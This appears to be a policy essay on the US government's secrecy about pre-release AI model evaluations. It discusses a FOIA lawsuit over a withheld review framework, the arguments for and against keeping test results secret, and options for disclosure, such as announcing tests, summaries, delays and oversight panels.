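The June order also called for a voluntary framework, which officials say they finished on 1 August. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order says its section on the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing, but outsiders would need to read the framework to check whether it stays within that limit.

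Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In its complaint, it called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, on the group's website, that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without congressional oversight. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework.

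By mid-September the White House science office had released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) reports learning little from them except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all the defendants that it had found 30 relevant records and would not release any part of them.

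The office had to list the records it was withholding. The table draws on Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Withheld | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privilege for internal or presidential discussions |
| A draft of the executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Privilege for internal discussions and legal advice |
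| 28 messages to labs about which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

Officials wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This is plausible for some of the material, such as the level of hacking skill at which the government starts to worry. It is harder to believe for all seven pages of the framework, since the government has already published an outline in the executive order. For example, a sentence on whether developers may comment on the results would not help an attacker.

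The claim of privilege may also be weak for the framework itself, because American courts have generally held that the protection for internal deliberation does not cover a final policy that an agency applies. But the government could still win on national security grounds alone. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

A government's secrecy can also protect companies. Officials justified withholding the messages to labs partly on the grounds that the names of the trusted partners came from the labs' confidential customer lists.

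### Reasons for secrecy

The government has not explained the halt in detail, but there are reasonable arguments for one. Criminals could learn from a detailed report which model to use and which kinds of attack it does best. Rival states could learn from it how far American models have advanced and which abilities American testers don't know how to measure. If the NSA based its test tasks on real weaknesses in government systems, publishing even the list of tasks would be dangerous.

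Companies may also share more if the information stays private. The June order promises confidentiality and protection for intellectual property. Under a voluntary system, a lab that expected everything to be published might withhold its unedited reasoning transcripts or not take part at all. The government would then know less about the models it most needs to understand.

These arguments are strongest for attack methods and for models not yet on sale, and much weaker for the overall test result of a model that anyone can buy. AISI published cyber results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, where Chinese and Russian intelligence services can read them. Labs also describe their models' hacking abilities in their own system cards. CAISI therefore probably hides little from a capable adversary by not publishing its results, but it deprives customers of an official check on what the labs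 say.

Some of the administration's allies want CAISI's reports to be public again. Sen. Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted that adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with models, but pointed out that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models and that open findings help other researchers.

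Secrecy also prevents the public from judging the tests. CAISI once published the faults it had found in its own tests, but a classified process could have similar faults that outsiders never find. The testers' capacity is also of some concern, because the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute.

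Test results kept in government files can still be at risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract attackers.

### What secrecy does to developers

Suppose CAISI tells only Northlight that testers got past Tern's safeguards within four hours. Northlight can fix the flaw, which is a benefit, but it can also advertise that Tern was tested without giving the result. CAISI could not correct the misleading impression without publishing the finding, so Northlight would have something close to a veto without negotiating for it.

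Legislators can question the companies directly but may not get full answers. In August, dozens of members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses. Both companies sent some information, but less than the members had demanded, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

Secrecy can harm a developer too. If officials leak that Tern is dangerous, or restrict it because of a classified test, Northlight can't point out that the grader wrongly passed four tasks. Anthropic had a similar problem in June, when the Commerce Department restricted two of its models without detailing its concern in writing. Secrecy also hurts a developer with unusually good safeguards, because it can't cite an official result to prove how good they are.

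The June order does not guarantee that developers will see their own results. Budd reads it as letting the NSA director decide when to share them, but it could also mean that the director decides only which models count as "covered frontier models". Under either reading, a developer has no stated right to see the assessment that put its model in that category.

### Announcing that a test took place

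The least a government could publish is the fact and scope of each test:

> CAISI tested Tern for cyber and biological risks in April and May, with and without its safeguards.

Disclosing that a model had been tested would give an attacker almost no information, but it would let customers learn something from a developer's silence. Suppose 30 of every 100 tested models have a serious weakness, and developers, who are free to publish the government's results, do so for 90 percent of the sound models and 20 percent of the weak ones. Then 24 weak models and seven sound ones would have no published result. A customer who knew that a model had been tested, and saw no result, should therefore put the chance of a serious weakness at 24 in 31, or about 77 percent.

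Suppose the government tests only half of all models and does not say which. Another 100 models, 30 of them weak, would also have no published result. The customer's estimate would fall to 54 in 131, or 41 percent, because the government might not have tested Tern.

Readers can't infer bad results from a developer's silence if a nondisclosure agreement stops developers from publishing good ones. The government would need to say whether developers are free to publish. So far, governments have only occasionally announced individual tests, as Britain did for GPT-6 Astra.

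### Summaries and delays

A short summary could give the conclusion without the evidence. American intelligence agencies often attach high, moderate or low confidence to their judgements, and an AI evaluator could do the same:

> We judge with high confidence that a skilled attacker could get past Tern's safeguards. We have low confidence in our estimate of how long this would take.

State evaluators do not appear to use a formal confidence scale, though AISI came close to one in its post on Claude Mythos Preview by stating what its tests could not establish.

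A confidence rating shows how sure the testers are, but readers still have to trust them. That would be difficult if CAISI's staff reported to the White House while the White House was promoting the companies under test. The evaluator could make its summary easier to check later by including a specific prediction, for example that the same method would not work on Tern's successor.

Delayed publication suits findings that become less dangerous with time, such as a jailbreak that Northlight is about to block. The joint American and British report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out four weeks after the model, though the delay may not have been deliberate.

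A delay in publishing findings needs an end date. The Journal's sources called the June instruction a pause, but by 8 November it had lasted 152 days, a month longer than Tern would be on sale. A better rule would be to publish findings on a fixed date unless a senior official signs a new order explaining why the danger remains.

### Review by Congress or an inspector general

Officials could confidentially give the full findings to a committee of Congress. Two proposals from the summer of 2026 would require some reporting to Congress, but neither would guarantee that the public sees CAISI's results.

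The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give CAISI's successor a basis in law and $20 million a year. The Commerce Department would send two committees an annual report on the centre, covering any new AI abilities that could affect national security. But the centre's director could choose whether to publish an evaluation, so an informal instruction from the White House might still be enough to stop its publication.

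The bill would also exempt information provided by companies from FOIA and forbid the centre to publish it without their consent. A company might argue that this covers test results too, as with the five-year confidentiality clause in NIST's food-safety contract. Congress could prevent that argument by stating that test results belong to the government.

The FRONTIER Act mainly sets duties for developers. Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says large developers would have an independent audit every year and publish a redacted version. If the Commerce Department restricted a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to state its reasons and send the order to Congress. The developer could get a fast hearing, where the department would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

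Legislators can ask officials harder questions than a customer can, and can cut an agency's budget if they dislike the answers. But a legislator who learns in a classified briefing that Tern is unsafe generally can't warn the public. The Commerce Department's inspector general could conduct a narrower review of whether officials classified a result because it was dangerous to publish or because it was embarrassing. No such review of AI testing appears to be public.

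### Letting someone else judge the secrecy claim

Under FOIA, a federal judge can read withheld records in private and order an agency to release them, so the Protect Democracy lawsuit has already brought an independent judge into the dispute over AI testing. But judges usually defer to officials on national security, and a judge may not know whether a particular benchmark task would help an attacker.

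FOIA is also slow. The backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete simple requests, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. Tern would be off the market by then. Protect Democracy got its refusal sooner, in 84 days, but it had to sue.

A small standing panel could decide faster. It might have a retired judge, a security official and two technical experts with security clearance, none of them employed by a lab or by the agency that ran the test. CAISI would publish each result by a set date unless the panel agreed that a particular passage was dangerous. Northlight could send the panel corrections through a lawyer with clearance, even if its engineers could not see the whole report. Neither the House bill nor the FRONTIER Act would create such a panel.
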